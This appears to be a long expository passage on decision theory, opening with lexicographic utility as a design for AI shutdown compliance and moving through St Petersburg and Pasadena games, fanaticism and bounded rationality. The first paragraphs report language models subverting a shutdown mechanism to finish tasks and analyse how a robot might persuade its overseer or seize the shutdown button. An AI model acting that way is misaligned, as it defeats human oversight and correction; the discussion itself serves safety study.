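Lexicographic utility may work better when the higher good is an action that an agent either takes or doesn't. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proposed it for robots that have to shut down when told to, giving the shutdown instruction strict priority. Thornley instead proposed giving such agents preferential gaps. Benavoli and his colleagues were responding partly to an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

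A first attempt uses an ordinary utility function that adds a bonus for following instructions to the value of the robot's task. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, because a robot with a fixed preference for running or for shutting down would interfere with the button, as in Thornley's theorem. It also has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 is enough for a robot with one task left, but a robot with three tasks left could gain 30 by staying on, so it would disobey. Since there is no limit to how many tasks a robot might have, no finite bonus is always large enough.

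Giving a robot an infinite bonus for obeying instructions fails for the same reason as Pascal's infinite prize. If the robot obeys, a task worth 8 gives it ∞ + 8 and a task worth 3 gives it ∞ + 3. Both equal ∞, so the robot obeys but has no reason to choose the more valuable task. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a list of two utilities. The first is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. The second matters only when the first is tied, so the robot prefers (1, 8) to (1, 3), and prefers either to (0, 30).

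They also recommend building the first utility into the robot and letting it learn only the second from people's choices. If the robot had to learn both, and its data didn't record which instruction the person had given, it would learn to prefer running or shutting down, whichever was more common in the data.

Ties in the first utility are common here, because every act that follows the instruction scores 1. The robot can then use its second utility to choose between those acts, which the patient almost never could. But this requires the robot to be certain whether it will comply. Otherwise its first expected utility is the probability of complying, and ties become rare, as they were for the patient. If another check would reduce the risk of a failed shutdown from two in a billion to one in a billion, the robot would have to run it before doing anything useful.

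Benavoli and colleagues recognize this danger for other rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave strict priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive to get a coffee. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Such preparation makes obeying the instruction safer, but doesn't remove all uncertainty about whether the robot will carry it out.

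Their model also takes the person's instruction as given. If the robot could persuade the person not to shut it down, it would get (1, 30) by finishing its tasks, compared with (1, 0) for shutting down as instructed. It obeys in both cases, so the higher second utility makes persuasion the better choice for it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled choices over time, in which a robot might accept a loss now to gain control of the shutdown button later. They also leave open how to implement lexicographic utility in a real system.

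## Unbounded utilities and undefined expectations

An option can have infinite expected utility even if each of its outcomes has finite utility. This requires infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on how good they can be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover such options, because its proof assumes a finite number of outcomes. When theorists try to extend expected utility theory to these options, they find that several natural principles conflict.

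### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the best-known example in a letter in 1713. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility. The expected utility is

(1/2)(2) + (1/4)(4) + (1/8)(8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The St. Petersburg game pays 2^n units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n, so its expected utility is infinite. An expected utility maximizer would give up any finite prize to play, although the chance of winning more than 1,000 units is only 1 in 512.

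If the prizes are in dollars, the agent can avoid this result by valuing extra money less as it gets richer. Suppose the utility of x dollars is log₂ x. A prize of $2ⁿ then has a utility of n, so the game has an expected utility of 2, and playing is as good as a guaranteed $4. But the problem returns if the nth prize is raised to 2^(2ⁿ) dollars, because its utility is then 2ⁿ again. Only a limit on utility excludes every game of this kind.

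The philosopher Mark Colyvan later introduced the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. The Petrograd game is clearly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so they are equally good by the standard rule.

### Two games with no expected utility

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek presented a more troublesome game in 2004. In the Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss, and loses 2ⁿ/n if it comes on an even-numbered one. The first four payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3 and −4. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

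1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But if we follow each positive term with two negative ones, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, the same terms add up to half as much, about 0.35. We can reach any other total by reordering the terms. To get 10, we add positive terms until the sum passes 10, then negative terms until it falls below 10, and keep alternating. We can always cross 10 again because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity.

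The expected utility of an option should not depend on the order in which we list its outcomes. In the Pasadena game, the sum that would define it does depend on that order, so the game has no expected utility. Neither does the Altadena game, which pays one unit more in every state. If the same coin tosses decide both games, an agent that chooses Altadena is certain to do better, but the standard rule can't justify that choice because it relies on comparing expected utilities.

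Terrence Fine showed that the standard axioms don't settle the values of the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games either. The axioms are consistent with any finite values, including values that put Pasadena above the other two. Independence governs how an agent values mixtures of finitely many gambles, but it doesn't tie the value of a gamble to the values of infinitely many separate outcomes. In *Complex Expectations* (2008), Hájek and Nover took Fine's result as a reductio of the standard theory and called for new axioms.

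### Comparing two games directly

Colyvan's rule for comparing acts by their differences in each state, from *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), doesn't need a value for either game. Altadena always pays one unit more than Pasadena, so its advantage is

(1/2)(1) + (1/4)(1) + (1/8)(1) + … = 1

The Petrograd game likewise beats the St Petersburg game by exactly 1.

Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* describes several choices that Colyvan's rule doesn't settle. If the alternative to the Pasadena game is not playing, the differences are Pasadena's own payoffs, and their average is undefined. The rule also gives no answer if separate coins decide the Altadena and Pasadena games. The agent may win heavily in one while losing heavily in the other, so the positive and negative differences both add up to infinity. This is odd, because using a second coin doesn't change the chances in either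 game.

The rule can fail even in simple finite cases. Suppose an agent can make a large or a small bet on a coin toss, and a friend will toss a coin biased in the agent's favour if the bet is large and a fair coin if it is small. The probabilities depend on the agent's choice, so there is no single set of probabilities with which to weight the differences. Ordinary expected utility theory still applies and recommends the large bet.

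### Values from repeated play

In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Kenny Easwaran values a game by what happens when someone plays it many times. If a game has an ordinary expected utility, the player's average winnings over an endless series of plays will almost certainly converge to it. In the Pasadena game, the average never converges, because rare large wins and losses keep shifting it. But if we fix a large enough number of plays in advance, the average is very likely to be close to 0.69, which Easwaran calls the game's weak expectation.

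The Altadena game has a weak expectation of about 1.69. It is therefore better than the Pasadena game, whether or not the same coin decides both, and the Pasadena game is better than not playing. But in the St Petersburg game, the average winnings tend to keep growing with the number of plays, so the game has no finite weak expectation. Neither does the Petrograd game, so we can't use weak expectations to rank the two.

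It is also unclear why someone who will play only once should care about the average of many plays. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) notes that most philosophers think long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility fail, partly for this reason.

Easwaran later proposed a method that doesn't depend on repeated play. We ignore all wins and losses above a certain size, calculate the expected utility of what remains, and then let the size limit grow. This again gives 0.69 for the Pasadena game, because its payoffs never get smaller in size from one toss to the next, so raising the limit adds them in their original order. But the result depends on using the same limit for wins and losses. If the limit for losses were the square of the limit for wins, the method would give 0.35. According to Meacham, Easwaran was agnostic about the method because he had no principled argument for it.

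Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne combined the two approaches in 2016 by applying weak expectations to the differences between options. They also allowed the result to be a range. For example, a game could have payoffs of the same sizes as Pasadena's, with wins and losses ordered so that the running total rises towards 2, falls towards 1, and repeats this forever. The total never settles on a number, but it stays between 1 and 2, so playing seems better than not playing.

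### Lining up outcomes from worst to best

Meacham compares options without matching their payoffs state by state. We can picture each option's outcomes arranged from worst to best along a line of length 1, with each outcome taking up a length equal to its probability. We then subtract one option's utility from the other's at each point and average the differences. It doesn't matter whether the options depend on the same coin toss, or whether the agent's choice affects the probabilities. If the differences have no ordinary average, Meacham uses Easwaran's size limits and a simpler version of Lauwers and Vallentyne's ranges.

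| Rule | Petrograd or St Petersburg | Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | Pasadena or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Tie | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Colyvan's relative expectation | Petrograd by 1 | Altadena by 1 | No verdict | No verdict |
| Easwaran's weak expectation | No verdict | Altadena by 1 | Altadena by 1 | Pasadena by 0.69 |
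| Meacham's rule | Petrograd by 1 | Altadena by 1 | Altadena by 1 | Pasadena by 0.69 |

Meacham's rule also guarantees stochastic dominance, because the dominant option's line is never lower than the other's at any point.

### Double or nothing

Strangely, stochastic dominance can require an agent to refuse a fair bet on its St Petersburg winnings before it learns what they are. Suppose the agent can choose, before the game begins, to stake whatever it wins on a fair toss for double or nothing. The original game gives a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Adding the toss replaces the 1/2 chance of 2 with a 1/2 chance of nothing and leaves the other chances unchanged, so the agent must refuse it. On Meacham's theory, accepting the toss is one unit worse than refusing it. But once the agent knows its prize, the toss has the same expected utility as keeping the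 prize.

An agent can't accept all three of these principles: (1) every prize is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between double the prize and nothing; (2) stochastic dominance holds; and (3) an agent that would be indifferent between two options whatever it learned about the prize should also be indifferent before learning it. The third extends the sure-thing principle to infinitely many possibilities. Teddy Seidenfeld and his colleagues proved a related impossibility result in 2009, and Paul Christiano has published others.

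Lauwers and Vallentyne respond by giving up stochastic dominance. Meacham keeps it, because he thinks that all that matters to an agent that cares only about money is how likely each option is to yield each amount. He concludes that some principles that hold for finitely many outcomes fail for infinitely many. For example, the game is worth exactly as much as before if the agent stakes only the first thousand possible prizes on double or nothing, but it becomes worse if the agent stakes every possible prize.

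This leaves the agent open to a money pump, though it may otherwise be an acceptable oddity of infinite sums. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Once the agent learns its prize, an exploiter offers a ticket to a new game in exchange for the prize and a fee of one unit. The agent accepts, because its prize is finite and a new game is worth more than that even after the fee. Whatever the prize was, the agent ends up with a St Petersburg ticket minus one unit, which is worse than the ticket it started with. An agent that foresees this would pay to avoid learning its prize, much as an agent with a risk function may pay to avoid free information. On Gustafsson's view, the fact that no real exploiter could guarantee the prizes doesn't excuse the agent.

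Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs drew attention to the problem behind this pump. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, explains that no guaranteed outcome could be exactly as good as the game. Any finite outcome is worse than the game. If the outcome is worth 100, for example, a version of the game that stops after 101 tosses already has an expected utility of 101, and the full game is better still. An infinitely good outcome is better than the game, because an agent that traded it for a ticket would be certain to win only a finite prize and regret the trade.

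### A smaller kind of infinity

Ord still assigns the game a value by adding the contributions of the prizes in order of size, up to prizes of ω units, where ω is an infinite hyperreal number. Prizes of up to N units contribute a total of log₂ N, rounded down, to the expected utility. For example, prizes of up to 8 units contribute 3. Ord therefore values the whole game at log₂ ω, rounded down.

The value assigned to the St Petersburg game is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing, so the agent no longer treats the two as equal. If salvation is worth ω, as on some versions of Pascal's Wager, then any ordinary positive chance of it is better than playing the game. Continuity therefore fails, unless the agent can use infinitesimal probabilities.

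The game's value depends on how we add. If we add toss by toss, each toss contributes 1, and ω tosses make the game worth ω. If we add in order of prize size, doubling every prize does not double the game's value. Each prize then contributes 2, but there is one fewer prize below any given limit, so the doubled game is worth 2 units less than twice the original.

This way of adding has a worse problem with the Petrograd game, whose prizes are 3, 5, 9 and so on. If we count only prizes of up to 8 units, the St Petersburg game is worth 3, while the Petrograd game is worth 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75, because its third prize is over the limit. If we raise the limit to 9, the Petrograd game is ahead by 3.875 to 3. It falls behind again at 16, 32 and every later power of two. Hyperreal numbers require a convention, called an ultrafilter, about which limits to count when a comparison keeps reversing like this.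 Some conventions put the Petrograd game below the St Petersburg game. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if every convention agrees, so this method doesn't settle that the Petrograd game is better.

Ord recognizes that his method handles shifted and stretched utilities badly. He suggests adding along the line of probabilities instead, from the worst outcome to the best, as Meacham does. The Petrograd game would then be better by an amount infinitely close to 1, and doubling every prize would exactly double the game's value. The money pump would remain, since the agent would still value a new ticket above any prize it had won. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than all its possible outcomes.

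### Putting a ceiling on utility

Vann McGee argued in 1999 that utility should have an upper limit. Suppose no prize can be worth more than 2²⁰ units, or about a million. The first 20 terms of the St Petersburg sum are still 1 each, and the later ones add up to 1, so the game is worth 21. If the limit is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, the game is worth 41. If utility also has a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility, and the conflict over double or nothing disappears because the agent can't keep doubling its utility.

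The drawback of a ceiling on utility is that it affects ordinary choices between finite options. Suppose an agent gives saving x million lives a utility of 1 − 2⁻ˣ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 20 million lives for certain then has a utility less than a millionth below the ceiling. The agent would therefore choose it over any gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of saving nobody, even one that would otherwise save trillions.

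Ord objects to this consequence. Someone might think that creating one more happy life is equally good however many others there will be, and a bounded utility function rules this out. He thinks it would be rash to change our values about finite cases only to avoid difficulties with infinite ones. But a constructivist about utility needn't see a bound as a change of values. If an agent wouldn't take the risk for any number of lives, a bounded function describes its preferences.

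### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent can also keep its utilities unchanged and treat very small probabilities as zero, as the patient choosing a hospital might have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, and its recent defenders include Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton. If the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million, it counts only the first 19 prizes of the St Petersburg game, because the chance that the first heads comes on toss 20 is 1 in 1,048,576. The game is then worth 19, and the Pasadena game is worth about 0.72, the sum of its first 19 terms.

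As in the patient's case, the results depend on how we group the outcomes. Suppose we combine all the remaining prizes into one outcome, "the first heads comes after toss 19". Its probability is 1 in 524,288, which is too high to ignore. If it happens, the rest of the game is a St Petersburg game with prizes over 500,000 times larger, so the expected utility is infinite again.

We can also divide the outcomes more finely. If the game comes with a random ticket number from one to a million, and we count each combination of prize and ticket number as a separate outcome, no outcome has a probability above one in two million. The agent now ignores every outcome and values the game at nothing, although the ticket number doesn't affect what it wins.

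To avoid this, the agent could order the outcomes by utility and ignore only the best and worst ones, stopping before the total probability ignored at either end reaches one in a million. The St Petersburg game is then worth 20, because the chance of needing more than 20 tosses is just below one in a million. Ticket numbers and labels no longer matter. But an agent that gives ignored outcomes no weight at all still violates stochastic dominance. It sees no reason to take a free ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a city, or to prefer a gamble that offers better prizes only beyond the cutoff.

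### Tiny chances of vast goods

The same choice between limiting utility, ignoring small probabilities and accepting strange results arises with finitely many outcomes. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than any guaranteed modest good. Tarsney cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A project with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of securing that future would save 10²² lives on average, over a trillion times the number of people now alive. Someone maximizing the expected number of lives saved must choose that project over one guaranteed to save millions of people today.

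Fanaticism is hard to reject outright. Suppose an agent will always accept a 1% relative reduction in its chance of success if the prize becomes ten times larger. It then prefers a 99% chance of saving 10 lives to saving one life for certain, and a 98.01% chance of saving 100 lives to that. After 1,375 such steps, its chance of saving 10¹³⁷⁵ lives is less than one in a million. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer this chance to saving one life for certain. The same reasoning applies if the chain starts with saving a billion lives for certain.

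Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas base a paradox on a chain of this kind. To avoid fanaticism, the agent must reject transitivity or refuse one of the steps. An agent with bounded utility refuses once the prize's utility is close enough to the upper bound, even though the next prize is ten times larger and only slightly less likely. An agent that ignores tiny probabilities refuses the step that would take the probability of winning below its cutoff, even though that step is the same kind as the one before.

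Whether expected utility theory leads to fanaticism depends on what utilities represent. If they represent only an agent's preferences over lotteries, as constructivists think, the agent can avoid long shots by valuing each extra life less as the numbers grow. But the axioms also permit an agent so cautious that it prefers a 51% chance of saving ten lives to a 50% chance of saving a thousand. A realist can rule out this caution by holding that saving twice as many lives is twice as good and that rational agents maximize expected goodness, but this leads to fanaticism.

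Ord's theory is fanatical about infinite goods. He doubts that assigning long shots a lower value is the solution, and suggests that morality may sometimes permit people to choose an option that isn't the best.

### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney tries to show that a rational agent must accept reasonable gambles but may decline extreme long shots. He proposes that an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. In the infinite games, this rule requires the agent to choose Petrograd over St Petersburg and Altadena over Pasadena, even if the two games in each pair use different coins. It leaves open the choices between Pasadena and nothing, and between the St Petersburg game and any guaranteed prize above 2, when each is considered in isolation.

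On its own, this rule is too permissive, since it also allows the preference for a 51% chance of saving ten lives. Tarsney's main idea is that the rule becomes much stricter when the agent cares about the total value in the world and doesn't know how much of that value is unaffected by its choice. He calls this background uncertainty.

Suppose the agent can save one life for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates, because the first gives a higher chance of saving at least one life and the second gives a higher chance of saving three. Now suppose the value of everything else, measured in lives, is uncertain. Its probability falls off exponentially on both sides of a central value, and its average distance from that value is d.

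For the gamble to dominate, it must be at least as good as the safe option at avoiding very low totals. Saving one life multiplies the chance of falling below a very low total by e^(−1/d), and saving three lives multiplies it by e^(−3/d). The gamble is therefore at least as good if

½(1 + e^(−3/d)) ≤ e^(−1/d)

This holds when d is at least about 2.1. The gamble is then also at least as likely to reach every higher total, so the agent must take it.

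A one-in-a-million chance of saving 1.5 million lives also saves 1.5 lives in expectation, but d must be at least 1.7 million before this gamble can dominate saving one life for certain. Similarly, even if d is a million, an agent may save 21 lives for certain instead of playing a St Petersburg game with lives as prizes.

Tarsney's approach therefore makes long shots optional only when their probabilities are small enough compared with the agent's uncertainty about things its choice doesn't affect. Someone thinking about the total value in the world may well be unsure of it by much more than 1.7 million lives, and would then have to accept the one-in-a-million gamble.

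Tarsney's results also require the probabilities of very high and very low background values to fall no faster than exponentially. If the background value follows a normal distribution, the 50% chance of saving three lives never dominates saving one for certain, however wide the distribution is.

An agent that follows only stochastic dominance also needn't be consistent across choices. It can make the Allais choices, for example, because neither lottery in either pair dominates the other. But Tarsney's results also apply to expected utility maximizers who always prefer more total value, since they must respect stochastic dominance. If such an agent has a bounded utility function over the total value in the world, enough background uncertainty will force it to take ordinary gambles like the one on three lives, however cautious it would be if nothing else were at stake.

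## Counting the cost of deliberation

Leonard Savage noticed in 1967 that, under his own theory, someone betting on a distant digit of π should bet as if they already knew it, because the digit follows from the definition of π and the theory assumes logical omniscience. In practice they would have to calculate the digit, which might cost more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. An agent facing this bet may have preferences that satisfy every axiom and lack only the time or computing power to act on them.

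The simplest change to the theory is to treat thinking as another act, and to maximize expected utility after subtracting the disutility of thinking. Halpern and Pass trace this proposal in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free information. Good accepted that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" when better ones take more work.

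### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an agent is about to choose an option, but thinks that further analysis has a 0.3 chance of revealing another option that is better by 20. The analysis is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent should do it only if it costs less than 6. More generally, if a calculation costs k and gives result r with probability P(r), its net value is

Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − k

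Without k, this is the gain from free information, which Good proved is never negative. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, an agent that stops deliberating doesn't contradict the theorem, because deliberation has a cost.

A calculation is worthless by itself if no possible result would change the agent's choice, so an agent that evaluates its calculations one at a time may stop too early. Suppose it can take a sure 10 or an option that is worth 18 if it passes two independent tests and 0 otherwise, with a 1/2 chance of passing each test. After one pass, the option has an expected utility of only 9, so the first test alone can't change the choice. Together, the tests have a 1/4 chance of improving the result by 8, so they are worth 2. If each test lowers utility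 by 0.5 and the agent runs the second only after a pass, testing lowers expected utility by 0.75. This is less than 2, so the agent should start testing.

Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, which he first presented in 1987, applied this approach to medical computer systems. He separated the value of knowing more about the patient from the downsides of the computation, such as the delay before treatment. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 100. A complete analysis takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time, while an approximation takes one minute and is right 90% of the time. If each minute of delay reduces the value by 2, the complete analysis is worth 95 − 20 = 75 and the approximation 90 − 2 = 88. For a patient in no danger, each minute might reduce the value by only 0.1, which would make the complete analysis better,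 at 94 compared with 89.9.

Horvitz also argued that computer scientists paid too much attention to how long a method takes to finish. When the available time is uncertain, a method that gives a rough answer early and keeps improving it can be worth more than one that gives a perfect answer only at the end.

### Choosing an algorithm

Halpern and Pass built a general model in which the agent chooses an algorithm and the algorithm chooses the action. They represent algorithms as Turing machines, which are idealized computer programs. If machine M receives input t in state s, it produces an output O(M, s, t) and has a cost C(M, s, t), which could reflect its running time, its use of memory or how hard it is to think of. The agent chooses the machine with the highest value of

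Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

One of their examples asks the agent whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and passing 1, and the agent has time for about a million steps of calculation. Only about 3.7% of these numbers are prime, so if the number is random, a program that immediately answers "not prime" has an expected utility of 0.963 × 10 − 0.037 × 10 ≈ 9.3. Learning a fast and perfectly reliable test would add only about 0.7. But if primes and non-primes are equally likely, always answering "not prime" has an expected utility of 0 and passing is worth 1, so the reliable test could be worth as much as 9.

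Some of the agent's uncertainty here is about mathematical facts, such as whether a given number is prime or how long a program will run on it. To represent this uncertainty, Halpern and Pass include impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. This drops the assumption of logical omniscience but keeps the usual formula for expected utility.

In the model, information can also have value when ordinary decision theory assigns it none. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination carry no information about the secret, so the usual calculation gives them no value. But an agent with time for 2²⁰ attempts is certain to open the safe if it knows those digits and has less than a one-in-a-million chance otherwise, so they are worth almost $1,000,000 to it.

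Halpern and Pass explain some familiar biases by taking the effort of deliberation into account. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, new professors chose them much more often than older professors who already had a plan. Someone who is fairly happy with their plan may reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the effort.

People also give too much weight to early evidence. Suppose someone must guess which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, and each piece of evidence points to the true one with probability 0.7. A correct guess is worth 1, and reading each piece of evidence subtracts 0.03. If they decide in advance how much to read, the best number is three pieces, which gives 78% accuracy and a net value of 0.694. Reading five would raise the accuracy to 84% but lower the net value to 0.687. The person therefore ignores all evidence after the third piece.

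### Limiting memory instead of charging for it

We could also limit how much computation an agent can do without penalizing the computation it does. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the two approaches to game theory, where Ariel Rubinstein penalized players for complicated strategies and Abraham Neyman limited the strategies they could use. A common way to limit an agent is to model it as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as signals arrive and has no memory beyond its current state.

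The economist Andrea Wilson worked out the best automaton for an agent that receives many signals about whether the world is good or bad and must eventually act on them. The automaton responds only to the strongest signal for each possibility. Its states form a line from "almost certainly good" to "almost certainly bad", and it rarely leaves either end once it gets there.

This can make two agents disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the states run from 0 for good to 4 for bad, and one agent starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. If the early signals are favourable, the agents move to states 0 and 1. When later signals show that the world is bad, the second agent can move to state 4 while the first is stuck in state 0. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals, so their order wouldn't matter.

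Halpern and colleagues studied an agent in a world that switches between good and bad with probability 0.001 per round. In each round, the agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that yields 1 if the world is good and −1 if it is bad. It gets a signal about the world only when it takes the risk. In its lowest state, their automaton usually plays safe but occasionally takes the risk. In its other states it always takes the risk, moving up after the most favourable of four signals and down after the least favourable.

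An agent that always knew the state of the world would earn 0.5 per round on average. The automaton earned more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two, while always taking the risk would earn 0. Halpern and colleagues proved that the automaton's payoff approaches the ideal as its number of states grows, provided the world changes rarely enough, but they did not prove that it is the best automaton of its size.

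*Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026) considers an agent that examines an endless sequence of options of finitely many kinds. It proves that a finite automaton can carry out any decision rule that always stops eventually. Such a rule must always stop within some fixed number of options, since otherwise we could construct a sequence on which it never stopped. The automaton therefore needs only finite memory, but it may need an enormous amount. To remember the exact order of ten options of ten possible kinds, it could need over a billion states.

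The choice between penalizing memory use and limiting it matters when the stakes change. If we multiply every payoff by 100, the best five-state automaton stays the same, because its memory has no other use. An agent that incurs a fixed penalty for each state would use more states.

### A price on departing from a default

A model that charges for computation needs a cost function. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive one from information theory. Their agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives the probability of each action before any deliberation. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P, and the agent pays more the further P is from Q. It maximizes

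Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The resource parameter β is high when deliberation requires few resources.

We can find the best policy by moving a little probability from one action to another, which must not improve the total. The gain from adding probability to action x is U(x) − (1/β)(log[P(x)/Q(x)] + 1), so at the best policy this must be equal for all actions. Rearranging gives

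P(x) = Q(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the table shows how often the agent chooses the better one.

| Resource parameter β | Default chooses the better action half the time | Default chooses it a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With an even default and β = 1, the agent's expected utility is 0.73 and its penalty is 0.11, which leaves 0.62. Always choosing the better action would give an expected utility of 1 but a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69, leaving 0.31, while keeping the default would give 0.5. So the agent does best by randomizing. An ordinary expected utility maximizer never gains by randomizing, but this agent does because always choosing the better action would raise its penalty by more than its expected utility.

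The formula also makes the agent think harder when more is at stake. If β is 1 and the actions are worth 5 and 0, the agent chooses the better one 99% of the time, the same as when β is 5 and the actions are worth 1 and 0.

Bhandari (2026) shows in *Choice at Finite Capacity* that an agent with a fixed information budget behaves exactly like one that faces a suitable penalty per unit of information. In the example with β = 1, a budget of 0.11 would lead to the same policy. If the stakes rose, the agent with a fixed penalty would use more information, while the agent with a fixed budget could not.

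Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, explain the logarithm by treating deliberation as a search. The agent samples possibilities at random until it hits a target, which takes 1/p samples on average if each sample hits with probability p. They assume that the cost of a search, f(p), depends only on p, that harder searches cost more, and that when the agent narrows the possibilities in two stages, the costs of the stages add. Then f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and the only functions that meet these conditions are positive multiples of −log p.

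The assumption about stages is questionable. With a logarithmic cost, finding one option among a million has only twice the cost of finding one among a thousand. This is reasonable if the agent can first find the right group of a thousand and then search within it. But if the options are unordered and the agent must inspect them one by one, the larger search takes a thousand times as long, and a cost measured in time would be proportional to 1/p.

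The default also needs a justification. Suppose we list the worse of the two actions twice under different names and give all three entries equal default probabilities. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the better action falls from 0.73 to 0.58, although the agent's real options haven't changed. A default based on the agent's past behaviour would avoid this, but it would also preserve bad habits, as the last column of the table shows.

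### The best use of limited resources

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are the best-known advocates of resource-rational analysis, which explains behaviour by working out the best use an agent could make of its limited time, memory and computation. Resource rationality is also a normative idea. If nobody with the same limits could do better with a different procedure, it seems unfair to call the agent irrational for failing to meet a standard that ignores those limits. Halpern and colleagues take a similar view of the biases they explain.

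This justifies the agent's procedure, but it doesn't show that the resulting beliefs are correct or well supported. Wilson's first agent still believes that the world is good after plenty of evidence that it is bad. The agent may have been right to adopt its rule, since every rule with five states makes some mistakes, but anyone who knows how the rule works has a reason to distrust the beliefs it produces.

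The defence also depends on whether the limits are real. A juror who can take notes isn't restricted to five states, so the best five-state rule doesn't excuse them for ignoring late evidence. The professor who never compared health plans has a good defence if comparing them would take a day and probably save $50, but a poor one if it would take ten minutes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, not every departure from expected utility theory is a candidate for modelling bounded rationality. An agent might keep its preferential gaps or its risk function even if deliberation took no time or effort, so accounting for that time and effort would neither explain nor justify these features.

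### Axioms for a cost of complexity

A constructivist will want to derive the cost of thinking from preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, worked towards an axiomatic framework for agents without logical omniscience. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, give axioms for agents that dislike complicated lotteries. Such an agent values a lottery L at

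V(L) = EU(L) − c(L)

where c(L) depends only on the probabilities of the different prizes and not on what the prizes are. A guaranteed prize has no such cost.

The main axiom replaces independence with a weaker condition. If two lotteries offer the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize in both with another that appears in neither must not change the agent's ranking. A second axiom requires the agent to respect stochastic dominance between lotteries with the same list of probabilities. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a condition on mixing in a shared prize, these axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences fit the formula. Further axioms make the cost depend only on the number of different prizes and ensure that it never falls as that number grows.

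Dong and Mononen apply this version to an experiment by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger. Participants valued a lottery with a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20. When the experimenters replaced the $20 prize with equal chances of $19.50 and $20.50, the average valuation fell by 47 cents. Dong and Mononen estimate that expected utility accounts for less than one cent of this drop. Moving the two new prizes further apart made little further difference. Describing the original 60% chance of $20 as two separate 30% chances also had little effect. Participants seem to have disliked having a third possible prize.

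A cost of complexity can also explain the Allais choices. L₁ and L₂ each have two possible prizes, so the cost doesn't affect their order. L₃ has three, while L₄ is a guaranteed million. With the utilities for money from the regret example, L₃'s expected utility is only 0.01 higher than L₄'s before costs, so the agent prefers L₄ if having three possible prizes instead of one adds a cost of more than 0.01.

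We could test this explanation against regret and a risk function. Suppose L₄ paid $999,999, $1,000,000 or $1,000,001 with the same probabilities as the three prizes in L₃. L₄ would then be as complicated as L₃, so an agent that dislikes only complexity would switch to L₃. An agent that feared regret or cared about risk would still want the near-certain million.

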